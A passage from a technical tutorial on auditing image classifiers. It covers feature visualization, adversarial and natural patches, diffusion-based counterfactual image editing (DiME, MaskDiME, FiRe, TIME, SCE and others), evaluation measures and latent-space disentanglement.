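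| A generator draws the picture | Realistic objects and scenes | Anything the generator can't draw |
| Only real photographs | Natural features | Anything missing from the collection |

The last two restrictions give the most natural pictures, but they bring back the correlations in the data. *Feature Visualization* warns that it may then be unclear which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator.

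### Evolving pictures through queries

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran the search without gradients in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Their evolutionary algorithm stores the best picture found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these pictures, changes it at random and submits the result to the classifier. The new picture replaces the stored one for any class where it scores higher. Each query returns scores for all classes, so a single run can cover 1,000 of them.

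The researchers represented the pictures in two ways. One was a list of pixel values. The other was a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns such as stripes and symmetrical shapes. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred recognisable objects with networks of this kind by selecting the pictures they liked, and the researchers hoped a classifier could guide the process in the same way.

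| Classifier | Description of the picture | Generations | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs, 1,000 classes | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People could not recognise most of these pictures. The digit classifier made mistakes on fewer than 1% of real digits, yet it classified static as a digit with almost complete confidence. For 45 of the photograph classes, static also scored at least 99%. *Feature Visualization* attributes such noise partly to the way a network's layers shape the gradient, but this search used no gradient, so the gradient can't be the whole cause. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns only to separate its classes, so it assigns every possible picture to one of them, including the vast number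 that look like nothing in its training data.

Many of the pattern pictures contained some feature of the class. The "starfish" picture had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" picture had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" picture had a grid of buttons. Pictures for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars. A picture can score highly with only the features that separate its class from the others, so the search doesn't have to produce a whole starfish. The blue suggests that water raises the "starfish" score, and recolouring it would test this. In a similar test, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements from their pictures. In many cases the score fell slightly, so the extra copies had contributed to it.

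They also showed the pictures to other networks. Two photograph classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top class to 64.4% of the pictures evolved on either one. For two networks with different designs, the figure was about 20%. If several networks assign a pattern to the same class, the pattern probably comes from their shared training data. A pattern that only one network assigns to the class may be an accident of its training, but that network still relies on it.

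The researchers added the evolved pictures to the training data as an extra class, retrained the network and ran the search again. For digits, new pictures still scored 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining. For photographs, the median score fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the extra class. It had learned the general style of the evolved pictures, so the lower scores don't show that it had stopped relying on the features in those pictures.

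### Searching a generator's latent space

*Fill in the blanks* (2024) describes how later work moved from adjusting pixels to searching a generator's latent space, the set of all lists of numbers that the generator can turn into a picture. Changing a few dozen or a few hundred numbers is easier than changing 150,000 pixel values, and almost every list gives a plausible picture.

Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues (2020), in *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI*, do this with queries alone. They train a generator G and look for the list z whose picture receives the scores y that they want:

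minimise over z: sum over classes k of ( S_k(G(z)) − y_k )²

For a typical "happy" face, y is 1 for "happy" and 0 for every other expression. The search starts with 50 random lists and keeps the 10 whose pictures give classifier outputs closest to y. It makes two changed copies of each, queries the classifier with the new pictures, and again keeps the best 10. Each change is 70% new random noise and 30% the change that produced the current list, because a change that helped once often helps again. The search stops when all 10 are close enough to y.

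They tried this on a classifier of seven facial expressions. All 1,000 runs produced a face that scored above 95%, after 263 queries on average. At the price used earlier, that is about 63 cents per face. Gradient descent, which had full access to the network, needed 378 passes on average and failed in 45 runs. A classifier of large photographs with 1,000 classes would probably need more queries.

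A GAN generated realistic faces only when trained on the same data as the classifier, which an outsider seldom has. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that learns by compressing examples into short lists of numbers and rebuilding them, also worked when trained on different data. It could generate surprised faces even when its training data contained none.

The method also works on text. Barbalau and colleagues searched for sentences that a classifier of film reviews would score above 95%. The search found "the film is well paced and it is not that good", which the classifier labelled positive, and "the film is not that bad", which it labelled negative. The classifier seems to rely on "good" and "bad" and mostly ignore "not", which anyone can check by testing a few more sentences.

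Their results are harder to interpret for a classifier that predicted from census records whether a person had a high income. The generated high earners were older, well educated and worked long hours, and all of them were men born in the United States. One of the generated low earners was born in Mexico, and the researchers inferred a bias against Mexicans. But the generator had learned from the same census, so it may have copied these patterns from the data whether or not the classifier uses them. Changing only the country of birth in real records would show whether the classifier uses it.

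If the generator is a text-to-image model, the user can search over written descriptions instead of lists of numbers. They generate several pictures from each description, average the classifier's scores for those pictures, and write variations on the best descriptions. The result is already in words, such as "a wooden hull on calm water". However, this search can only find features that words can express, and the generator may still add sky that the description doesn't mention.

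### Prototype generation

With gradient access, a search can adjust every pixel at once and doesn't need a generator to narrow the possibilities. Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, use this to restrict the image only weakly. They start with random pixels and adjust them until all classes are about equally likely. Then, for 512 steps, they raise the raw score of one class while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. They also randomly shift, rotate and resize the image to discourage noise.

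They chose the strength of these random changes from 125 settings by comparing the network's activations for a generated image of a goldfish with those for 100 photographs of real goldfish. Generating a prototype requires only gradients, but tuning the random changes this way also requires real photographs and access to the network's internals.

Their prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the face in the one for "mortarboard" (the square graduation cap) was much fainter. They therefore predicted that the classifier would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns and would mistake a mortarboard for a gown when a face was visible.

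| Photographs | Accuracy | Average "academic gown" score |
|---|---|---|
| Gown, lighter-skinned person | 72.5% | 0.62 |
| Gown, darker-skinned person | 60% | 0.54 |
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 |

Both predictions came true, but chance could easily explain the first result, because with 50 photographs in each group, the difference of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 9. The second result is more convincing because the "academic gown" score rose fivefold. Both tests compare different sets of photographs, which may differ in more than skin colour or the presence of a face.

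### Asking for variety

A single picture shows only one way to reach a high score. In one version of the boat classifier described earlier, either a hull or water was enough. A search on that classifier could produce a picture of a hull without any water.

*Feature Visualization* describes a remedy, which is to generate several pictures at once and penalise them for being alike:

maximise: sum over pictures of z_c(x_i) − β × sum over pairs of similarity(x_i, x_j)

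The number β sets how strongly the pictures are pushed to differ. *Feature Visualization* measures their similarity using activations inside the network. Someone who can only query the classifier can compare the pictures directly or restart the search from different points. Nguyen and colleagues found that separate runs produced different patterns for the same class. Varied pictures can also correct a mistaken interpretation. A single picture suggested that one unit inside a network responded to the tops of dogs' heads, but a varied set showed that fur was enough to activate it. However, pushing the pictures to differ can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

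Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) describe a later version of Tagade and Rumbelow's method, with an added diversity term, in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants had to find features that the organisers had planted by training a classifier to associate them with a wrong class. Maximising the raw score tended to bring out the strong, natural features of a class and obscure the subtler planted ones, so Tagade and Rumbelow switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. The strong features still dominated many of the pictures.

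### Patches that work across many photographs

Some features matter only in combination with others. Robust feature-level adversaries, the method that led Casper and colleagues to paste a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, search for a small patch that changes the answer across many photographs of one class. A generator draws the patch, and the search adjusts the generator's internal values by an amount δ:

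minimise over δ: average of ( −ln P_target(photograph with patch) ) + penalty(patch)

The search averages over different photographs, patch positions and small distortions, so the patch can't depend on the details of one picture. Part of the penalty favours smooth patches. Optional terms favour patches that look realistic and resemble one definite thing other than the target class, because otherwise a search for "fly" could simply produce a picture of a fly. The search uses gradients, but patches made with a group of networks can also work on a network that wasn't used in the search.

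These patches can have much larger effects than real objects. Pasting in small photographs of the target class gave that class an average score of 0.0024. When the researchers printed their ten best patches and photographed them beside household objects, the target class averaged 0.312. Printing would have changed the exact pixel values, so the effect doesn't depend on them.

The patches that made the classifier label bees as flies showed coloured balls, which suggested using a traffic light. For each pair of classes, the researchers usually tried at most ten natural objects. They displayed the six photographs out of 50 in which the object worked best, so these examples exaggerate its usual effect.

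Casper, Li and colleagues later adjusted the generator's weights instead of the values for a single patch, so that it could produce any number of patches for the same purpose. Yun and colleagues refined this method as RFLA-Gen2, which also compares the classifier with a copy that has no planted features. RFLA-Gen2 set the competition's record for helping people recognise planted features, but an outside auditor rarely has such a copy.

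FEUD (Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion), another entry in the competition, turns a rough patch into a realistic picture in three stages:

1. Gradient descent finds a patch that raises the target class's score, with penalties for noise and for resemblance to that class.
2. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, provides a description of the patch.
3. A diffusion model redraws the patch with the help of that description.

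Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the competition. But a mistake in the description carries over into the final picture, and redrawing may remove whatever affected the classifier. The FEUD team guessed that one planted feature, a carrot, was a basket. Running the classifier on the redrawn picture shows whether it still has the original patch's effect.

### Patterns that people don't see

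The main weakness of all the methods in this section is that a picture can look meaningful while its score comes from something else. For example, a faint texture on the coloured balls in a patch might produce the whole effect, but a person would report the balls as the feature. This problem is harder to notice when a generator makes the picture attractive.

A simple check is to describe the visible feature in words, collect new pictures that fit the description, and measure their effect on the score. If the generated patch raises the score and the new pictures don't, the description doesn't capture what raised it. A feature that recurs in ten separate searches is a better candidate than one that appears once, although the ten results could share a texture that nobody notices. Natural photographs give stronger evidence because no search has shaped their fine details to suit this classifier.

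*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduces SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), a method that uses synthetic patches to find natural ones automatically. It first makes ten synthetic patches for a source class and a target class. It then records the activations of a late layer of the classifier for these patches and for 265,457 natural pictures. It selects the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of a synthetic patch, leaving out any that the classifier already associates with the target class. Finally, it pastes each selected picture into 50 photographs and keeps the ten that raise the target class's score most.

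Comparing activations narrows 265,457 pictures to 300, so testing each one in 50 photographs takes 15,000 queries instead of about 13 million. SNAFUE as a whole is not a query-only method, because it reads the network's internals to compare activations and needs gradients to make the synthetic patches. The final test uses only scores, so an investigator with a shortlist from another source could run it for about 36 dollars at the price used earlier.

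Cats made the classifier mistake envelopes for cartons, and young children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. Some associations were stranger, such as red and orange cars raising the score for "fiddler crab". The researchers attribute some of these associations to biases in the training data and others to how the network represents pictures.

They tested each of the 1,000 classes against the five classes the network most often confused with it. Of the 50,000 natural patches they selected, 6.9% changed the answer to the target class in at least half of the photographs, after subtracting the rate without a patch. Among patches cut from photographs of the target class, 10.4% did. Like a grey square, a pasted patch also covers part of the original object and adds sharp edges, so a fair test should include unrelated patches of the same size.

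The method mostly failed between dissimilar classes. The researchers tried to make photographs of clothing look like traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs, because cars need to recognise pedestrians. The synthetic patches usually worked in more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. Either the search missed the right natural pictures, or the synthetic patches worked through patterns that ordinary objects don't have.

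## Editing real images until the classifier changes its answer

A real photograph edited as little as possible is closer to the pictures the classifier normally receives than a synthetic patch is. The edited photograph is a counterfactual image, and comparing it with the original suggests which features affect the classifier's answer.

### Three requirements

A counterfactual image must stay close to the original, look realistic and receive the target class. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write this as a search for an edited image x′:

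minimise over x′: d(x, x′), provided that the classifier gives x′ the target class and x′ is in M

Here d measures the distance between the two images, and M is the set of all realistic images. Nobody can write out M, so a generator has to stand in for it. In practice, most methods turn the target class into a penalty instead of a strict condition. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give the usual form:

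minimise over x′: λ × (gap between the classifier's answer and the target) + d(x, x′)

A larger λ makes the classifier change its answer more often, but it also allows bigger changes to the picture.

For example, the invented boat classifier gives a boat on a trailer a score of 0.269. Adding water raises the score to 0.881, so a counterfactual image would show the boat with water added. The hull also raises the score, but it is already in the picture, so the edit doesn't change it. A counterfactual image therefore shows one change that is enough to alter the answer, but the classifier may use other features too.

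### Why editing pixels directly produces noise

Without the requirement of realism, the search usually ends with an image that looks the same as the original. The simplest version moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount η, in whichever direction raises the target score:

x′ = x + η × sign(gradient of the target score)

If the classifier is a weighted sum of pixel values, moving each value by η in the direction of its weight's sign raises the log-odds by η times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A 224 × 224 pixel colour picture has 150,528 values. Suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and each pixel value changes by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The log-odds then rise by 5.9, enough to take a score from 0.119 to 0.98. The edited image is close to the original and the classifier assigns it the target class, but nobody could name a feature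 that changed.

A generator prevents most of these edits because it has learned to draw patterns that occur in real images, which don't include faint noise spread over every pixel. But Bender and colleagues warn that a classifier's score can also vary erratically among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change tends to find such variations.

### Training a generator on the classifier's answers

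Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, a method by Singla and colleagues, trains a generator for one classifier. The user supplies a photograph and a desired score, and the generator redraws the photograph so that the classifier gives it that score. Requesting scores from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 produces a series of images in which the relevant features gradually become stronger.

Each round of training has five steps:

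1. The generator receives a photograph and a desired score α.
2. It redraws the photograph.
3. A second network, the discriminator, judges whether the result looks like a real photograph with that score.
4. The classifier scores the result, and a penalty measures the gap between this score s and α.
5. Another penalty applies if asking for the original score doesn't bring back the original photograph.

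For a classifier with two classes, the penalty in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

α ln( α / s ) + (1 − α) ln( (1 − α) / (1 − s) )

It is 0 when the scores match, and 0.37 when the desired score is 0.9 and the actual score is 0.5. To reduce it, the training program has to compute how each pixel of the redrawn picture affects the classifier's score, so the method needs gradient access. After training, the generator can edit a new photograph in one pass without using the classifier. A different classifier requires training a new generator.

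*DISSECT* (2021) points out that the method learns only one way to change the answer. If either a hull or water were enough for the classifier to answer "boat", the generator might always add water. A single series can still be informative, and researchers later used the method to audit skin-cancer classifiers.

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used a CycleGAN, a pair of GANs that learn to translate between two collections of images and back again. Trained without the classifier, the CycleGAN would learn every difference between healthy and diseased lungs, but the classifier might use only some of those differences. Mertes and colleagues therefore added the classifier's answers to the training objective.

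### Steering a diffusion model with gradients

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, avoided training a new generator for each classifier. Their method, DiME, uses a diffusion model trained on images of the same kind, such as faces, and steers it while it removes noise:

1. Add noise to the photograph x, which gives z = √a × x + √(1 − a) × noise. The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases.
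2. Make a completely denoised copy of z and give it to the classifier, which has learned only from clean images.
3. Calculate the gradient of a loss that combines the target class's score with the copy's similarity to the original.
4. Remove one step of noise from z, shifting the result in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.

If the classifier still gives its old answer, DiME starts again with more weight on the target class. Jeanneret and colleagues used 60 of the model's 200 noise steps, which left the general layout of the face intact. The method is slow because the repeated denoising in step 2 takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 passes through the diffusion model for each attempt.

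*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) extends gradient steering to ImageNet classifiers with a method called DVCE. An ordinary classifier's gradient often points towards noise, so DVCE adds a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial noise, whose gradients produce clearer objects. If the second classifier's gradient is more than a set angle from the gradient of the classifier being explained, DVCE projects it onto a cone around that gradient to bring it back within the angle.

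This makes the pictures clearer but their meaning less certain. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports that, in a check on 100 images, the two classifiers' gradients were more than 60 degrees apart in 97.7% of cases. Unrelated directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the two classifiers agreed on very little. The changes in a DVCE image may therefore show what the second classifier uses.

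The latent diffusion method doesn't need this second classifier. It edits a compressed version of the image, using a general diffusion model that can already generate many classes. To reduce noise, it discards parts of the classifier's gradient that conflict with the changes the diffusion model would make for the target class. This makes the edits more realistic, but it could also remove evidence of an odd feature that the classifier uses.

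### Keeping the edit local

DiME can change hair and background while adding a smile, which makes it hard to see which change mattered to the classifier. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lets only part of the image change at each step. For smiles, it selects the 5% of pixels with the largest classifier gradients, slightly enlarges that region, and resets everything outside it to the original. It recalculates the region at every step, so the region can follow the mouth as its shape changes.

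MaskDiME also replaces DiME's repeated denoising with a single estimate:

clean image ≈ ( z − √(1 − a) × predicted noise ) / √a

This estimate is fast but rough. Used alone, it changed the classifier's answer in 55.2% of images. Making the guidance eight times stronger raised the rate to 100% but left visible flaws. Adding the masks removed most of the flaws and kept the rate at 100%. The complete method was more than 30 times faster than DiME.

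Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, changed the noise schedule. Early in denoising, the image is so noisy that edits spread, and near the end there is too little noise left to make a large change. FiRe therefore stays at one intermediate level:

z = 0.6 × photograph + 0.4 × noise

FiRe corrects this noisy image up to 15 times. After each correction, a specially trained generator produces a clean picture in one pass for the classifier to score. Regions that have started to change remain editable, so a half-finished smile doesn't disappear. The process stops when the target class reaches a probability of 0.85. FiRe made 1,000 edits in 6.4 minutes, about a third of the time MaskDiME took.

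Both methods rely on an assumption about where the relevant feature is. A mask over a small part of the face works for smiles, but it could hide a classifier's reliance on lighting or a camera's colour cast. If the edits look local, a few are worth repeating without the mask.

Bender and colleagues changed the gradient instead. Their smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) first trains a copy of the classifier to imitate the original's answers but respond more smoothly to small changes in the image. It then follows the copy's gradient to edit the image and checks each result with the original classifier. To find a second counterfactual image, it blocks the changes it made in the first.

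For a classifier that detects blond hair, one edit changed the hair colour and another changed features associated with being male or female. The second edit suggests that the classifier uses gender as a clue to hair colour. A method that returned only the first edit would have missed this. SCE's search needs only the original classifier's answers, so someone without access to its gradients could in principle use SCE after training a copy on those answers.

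### TIME: learning a word for each class

The TIME method of Jeanneret and colleagues needs only the class that the classifier picks. It adds new words, or text tokens, for the classifier's classes to the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, which training adjusts while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

1. Learn a context token from a large collection of images. For portraits, it captures what the portraits have in common.
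2. Ask the classifier to label every image, and sort the images by its answers.
3. Learn one token for each class from the images that received that answer, including any that the classifier got wrong.
4. Take the photograph to edit and work backwards to a partly noisy version, using the token of its current class. A reversible procedure ensures that the same token would bring back the original.
5. Remove the noise again using the other class's token, and ask the classifier whether its answer has changed.

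In the last step, TIME also pushes the image away from its old class:

predicted noise = (1 + w) × prediction with new token − w × prediction with old token

With w = 3, the result is the prediction for the new class plus three times its difference from the prediction for the old class. If the classifier's answer doesn't change, TIME repeats the edit with more noise or a larger w. Jeanneret and colleagues trained the tokens in hours on a single older graphics card, whereas earlier methods needed days to train a generator. Having a commercial service label 10,000 images would cost about 24 dollars at the price used earlier.

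TIME learns the features that are common in images given a particular answer, and some of those features may have no effect on the classifier. In the earlier example, the boat classifier answers "boat" whenever a picture contains water, and most of those pictures also show sky. A token learned from them would include both water and sky, and the edit would probably add both. The final query would show that the whole edit changes the classifier's answer, but not which part of the edit was responsible.

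The method also needs many images that the classifier has already labeled. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes an alternative for people who have few. It uses the classifier's answers to variations of a single image to look for directions in a generator's latent space that change the answer. The same directions can then be used to edit other images. This alternative also requires only queries to the classifier, but it needs a generator whose latent space suits the kind of image being tested.

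### Edits that hide what the auditor is looking for

A method can make better-looking edits by refusing to make strange ones. Oueslati and colleagues' method, C-VCE, has a layer inside the diffusion model that predicts named concepts, such as "smiling" or "beard". The user switches a concept on or off, and the model redraws the face accordingly. The classifier's gradient determines which region may change:

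predicted noise = M × (prediction with the new concept) + (1 − M) × (noise that leads back to the original)

M is 1 in the regions that matter most to the classifier and 0 elsewhere. Training the model requires images with labels for all the concepts. When adding smiles, C-VCE changed the classifier's answer in 97.9% of images, compared with 99.8% for a latent version of DVCE. C-VCE's average change per pixel was 31% smaller.

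When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a rare combination in the training photographs, the latent version of DVCE changed the classifier's answer in 74.8% of cases and C-VCE in only 1.3%. They present C-VCE's low rate as a sign that it follows the correlations in the data. For an audit this is a serious drawback, because the auditor may specifically want to know how the classifier responds to unusual combinations. The low rate shows that the generator rarely drew the beard, and it gives almost no information about how the classifier would respond to one.

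Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, go further and penalise changes to features that they consider spurious. As they strengthened the penalty, fewer edits changed the classifier's answer. They concluded that many of the earlier successes had relied on changing spurious features. Someone looking for spurious features should leave this penalty out, or run the search with and without it and compare. The method also needs access to the network's internal representations to determine which features to protect.

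### What the usual measures miss

Researchers compare these methods with a standard set of measures, mostly on photographs of faces.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of edits that receive the target class | Edits that work through invisible noise |
| FID (Fréchet Inception distance) | Difference between the collections of edited and real images; lower is better | Flaws in a small edited region |
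| Split FID | The same, but comparing edits of one half of the photographs with the other half | Whether the classifier uses what changed |
| Identity kept | Share of edits that a face-recognition network matches to the original person | Changes to the background or lighting |
| Attributes changed | Average number of labelled attributes, out of 40, that another network sees change | Features without a label |
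| Diversity | Average difference between several edits of one photograph | Whether the differences matter to the classifier |

FID uses an image-recognition network to turn each picture into a list of numbers. If m₁ and m₂ are the averages of these lists for the two collections, and C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, then:

FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + trace( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

The table below gives results for adding or removing smiles in CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Zeng and colleagues compiled them for their comparison with FiRe.

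| Method | Flip rate | FID | Split FID | Identity kept | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 18.1 | 27.7 | 96.7% | 2.63 |
| Latent diffusion, text version | Not given | 13.6 | 25.8 | 99.1% | 2.44 |
| TIME | 97.1% | 11.0 | 23.8 | 96.6% | 2.97 |
| MaskDiME | 99.4% | 2.5 | 18.1 | 100% | 1.41 |
| FiRe | 99.9% | 2.0 | 17.9 | 100% | 1.22 |

TIME's FID is more than five times FiRe's, but its split FID is only a third higher. Much of the FID gap is probably because FiRe leaves most pixels unchanged, which automatically keeps its edits similar to the originals. Progressive Exaggeration isn't in this comparison, but on smaller versions of such portraits its FID for smiles was 35.8, against 3.2 for DiME and 0.7 for FiRe.

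Small differences in flip rate don't mean much. When Qiao and colleagues ran DiME on the same task themselves, they got 90.0% instead of 97.0%. The task matters more. TIME's flip rate was 89.9% when changing a person's apparent age, but it kept the person's identity in only 79.3% of cases. On street scenes, its flip rate was 81.8%.

Results on faces also may not hold for classifiers with many classes. Guo and colleagues report a comparison of methods for editing images so that ImageNet classifiers change their answer between "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse) and "zebra". DiME never succeeded, DVCE succeeded in 57.8% of cases, the latent diffusion method in 81% to 88%, and MaskDiME in 99.7%.

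A method can have a high flip rate even if most of its edits are useless as explanations. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to label portraits as smiling or not smiling, using images in which a small copyright tag tended to appear with one of the two labels. They tested whether each edit that changed this classifier's answer also changed the answer of a newly trained copy. DiME's edits changed the original classifier's answer in 88.5% of images, but only 12.4% of those edits also changed the copy's answer. SCE's edits changed the original's answer in 94.0% of images, and all of those edits also changed the copy's answer.

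This test favours SCE, which uses a similar copy of the classifier during its search. But the gap for DiME is too large to dismiss, because editing a visible feature that the classifier relies on should usually change a close copy's answer too. An auditor with enough images to train a copy can run the same check on any method's edits.

Counting changed attributes can also mislead, because the network that recognises the attributes was trained on the same photographs. It may have learned their correlations and so detect a change that isn't there. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore proposed the correlation difference, which compares how attributes change together in the edits with how they occur together in the data. A lower value counts as better, but it can still mislead an audit. If sky and water usually occur together, edits that always add both will match the data even if the boat classifier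 doesn't use sky.

Irrelevant changes can raise diversity scores in the same way. Over five runs per photograph, DiME scored 0.214 and MaskDiME 0.040. Guo and colleagues attribute much of DiME's higher score to changes in the background.

### Can specialists spot the edited image?

FID is a poor substitute for asking people who know the images well. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) asked such people about edited photographs of the retina in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. They trained classifiers to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) and used a version of DVCE to make healthy eyes look diseased and diseased eyes look healthy.

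Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three images at a time, two real and one edited, and had up to 20 seconds to find the edited one. They were right 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the edits came from an older method that doesn't use a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists found them 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%, partly because that method covered damaged areas with artificial-looking blood vessels.

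In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether eyes were healthy or diseased. They were right for 81% of the real images and 78% of the edited ones, which suggests that the edits added and removed recognisable signs of disease. But there were only 20 images of each kind, too few to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy. The researchers had also chosen edited images that more than five people had already mistaken for real ones, so the result applies to the method's best images.

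The method did less well on optical coherence tomography scans, which show a cross-section of the retina. Ophthalmologists identified the edited scan more often than chance for every diagnosis, and 66.7% of the time when the edit was meant to make a diseased eye look normal. The generator had filled cavities with plausible tissue but hadn't restored the thickness of the retina's layers.

The researchers also varied the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original photograph, which showed the trade-off between staying close to it and changing the classifier's answer.

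| Strength of the penalty | Healthy to diseased: answer changed | Diseased to healthy: answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 86.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 94.0% |

At 0.2, the edits removed more of the damage but also redrew the blood vessels. The researchers chose 0.5. Reporting only the successful edits would hide that the method failed more often on diseased eyes, especially badly damaged ones.

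Even a perfect realism score wouldn't show that the classifier uses the visible lesions. When Ilanchezian and colleagues used only the ordinary classifier's gradient, the lesions added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. Clear lesions appeared only when the team added the gradient of a second classifier, which was noise-resistant but less accurate. Some of what the specialists saw may therefore have come from the second classifier, as with DVCE on everyday photographs.

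### Choosing a method

Access narrows the choice first, and the available images and computing time narrow it further.

| What the investigator has | Method to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winning class, and thousands of suitable images | TIME | One query per image and a few hours of training |
| Only the classifier's outputs, and few images | Global Counterfactual Directions | A generator with a suitable latent space |
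| Gradients, and a diffusion model for this kind of image | MaskDiME | About a second per edit, with no training |
| Gradients, and many thousands of images to edit | FiRe | 8 to 20 hours of training on four graphics cards for each dataset |
| Gradients, and a need for a gradual series of images | Progressive Exaggeration | A new generator for each classifier |
| Gradients, and images with labels for many concepts | C-VCE | Training a diffusion model on the labelled concepts |
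| Gradients, and a suspicion that the classifier uses several features | SCE | Training a copy of the classifier, and several searches per image |

For most investigators with gradient access, MaskDiME is a sensible start because it can reuse existing models. If its masks seem too restrictive, DiME can run on the same diffusion model without them. Investigators who can only query the classifier should first check whether a text-to-image model can generate their kind of image. Stable Diffusion generates faces well, but it may produce poor X-rays or satellite images, in which case the edits will show the generator's weaknesses.

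With any method, it helps to edit 50 or more photographs in both directions between the two classes. A change that appears in only one edit may be due to the random noise. If edits towards "boat" repeatedly add water and edits away from it repeatedly remove water, water is a good candidate for testing. Failed edits are also worth viewing, since they may reveal a feature that the generator can't draw.

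### Several changes in one edit

Editing more photographs doesn't help separate features that always change together. If every edit towards "boat" adds both water and sky, a hundred edited photographs won't show whether the classifier uses the water or the sky. Pasting water and sky separately into an original photograph would show this immediately, but the edit doesn't separate them.

Changing one feature at a time is harder with faces, because ageing a face can change its skin, hair and shape together. On CelebA-HQ, TIME changed an average of 4.19 labelled attributes when it altered a person's age, while FiRe changed 1.46. Neither count includes features outside the dataset's 40 labelled attributes. Even a small edit can change several features, since a patch around the mouth can alter the lips, teeth and cheeks.

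Measuring the effect of one feature requires a generator that can change that feature without changing the others. *Explaining in Style* (2021) trains a generator together with the classifier, then searches the generator's controls for individual changes, such as larger pupils, that affect the classifier's score.

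## Separating the edits into single features

For the invented boat classifier, a list of single features would show an effect of 0.612 for water and 0 for sky. Someone with this list can rank the features, try them in combination and test each one on new photographs, which a combined edit doesn't allow.

The numbers in a generator's latent space, called latent coordinates, can serve as the controls if changing any one of them changes only one thing in the picture. Researchers call such coordinates disentangled.

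### Measuring disentanglement

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, measured how well the coordinates of StyleGAN2, a GAN that draws realistic faces, cars and bedrooms, match single features. They used three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

- Disentanglement is high if each coordinate controls at most one feature.
- Completeness is high if at most one coordinate controls each feature.
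- Informativeness is high if the coordinates are enough to predict which features the picture has.

StyleGAN2 first converts its random input into 512 intermediate numbers. The version for 1024 × 1024 pixel pictures then converts these into 9,088 style coordinates, each of which adjusts one channel inside the generator. Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with 40 classifiers and kept the 31 features that were common enough to test.

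| Numbers tested | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Intermediate numbers | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Style coordinates | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The style coordinates separate features best, probably because each one adjusts a single channel, while an intermediate number affects whole layers. Wu and colleagues found separate coordinates for whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. But the scores cover only 31 features, so a coordinate can still score well if it also changes something without a label.

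Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this result. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can learn disentangled coordinates from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, suppose a generator has two independent, normally distributed coordinates, one for the amount of water and one for the amount of sky. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent and normally distributed. A generator built on them would produce exactly the same collection of pictures, so you can't tell from the pictures alone which pair is right. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. StyleGAN2 seems to do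 so for faces, but every new generator needs to be checked.

### Training a generator for one classifier

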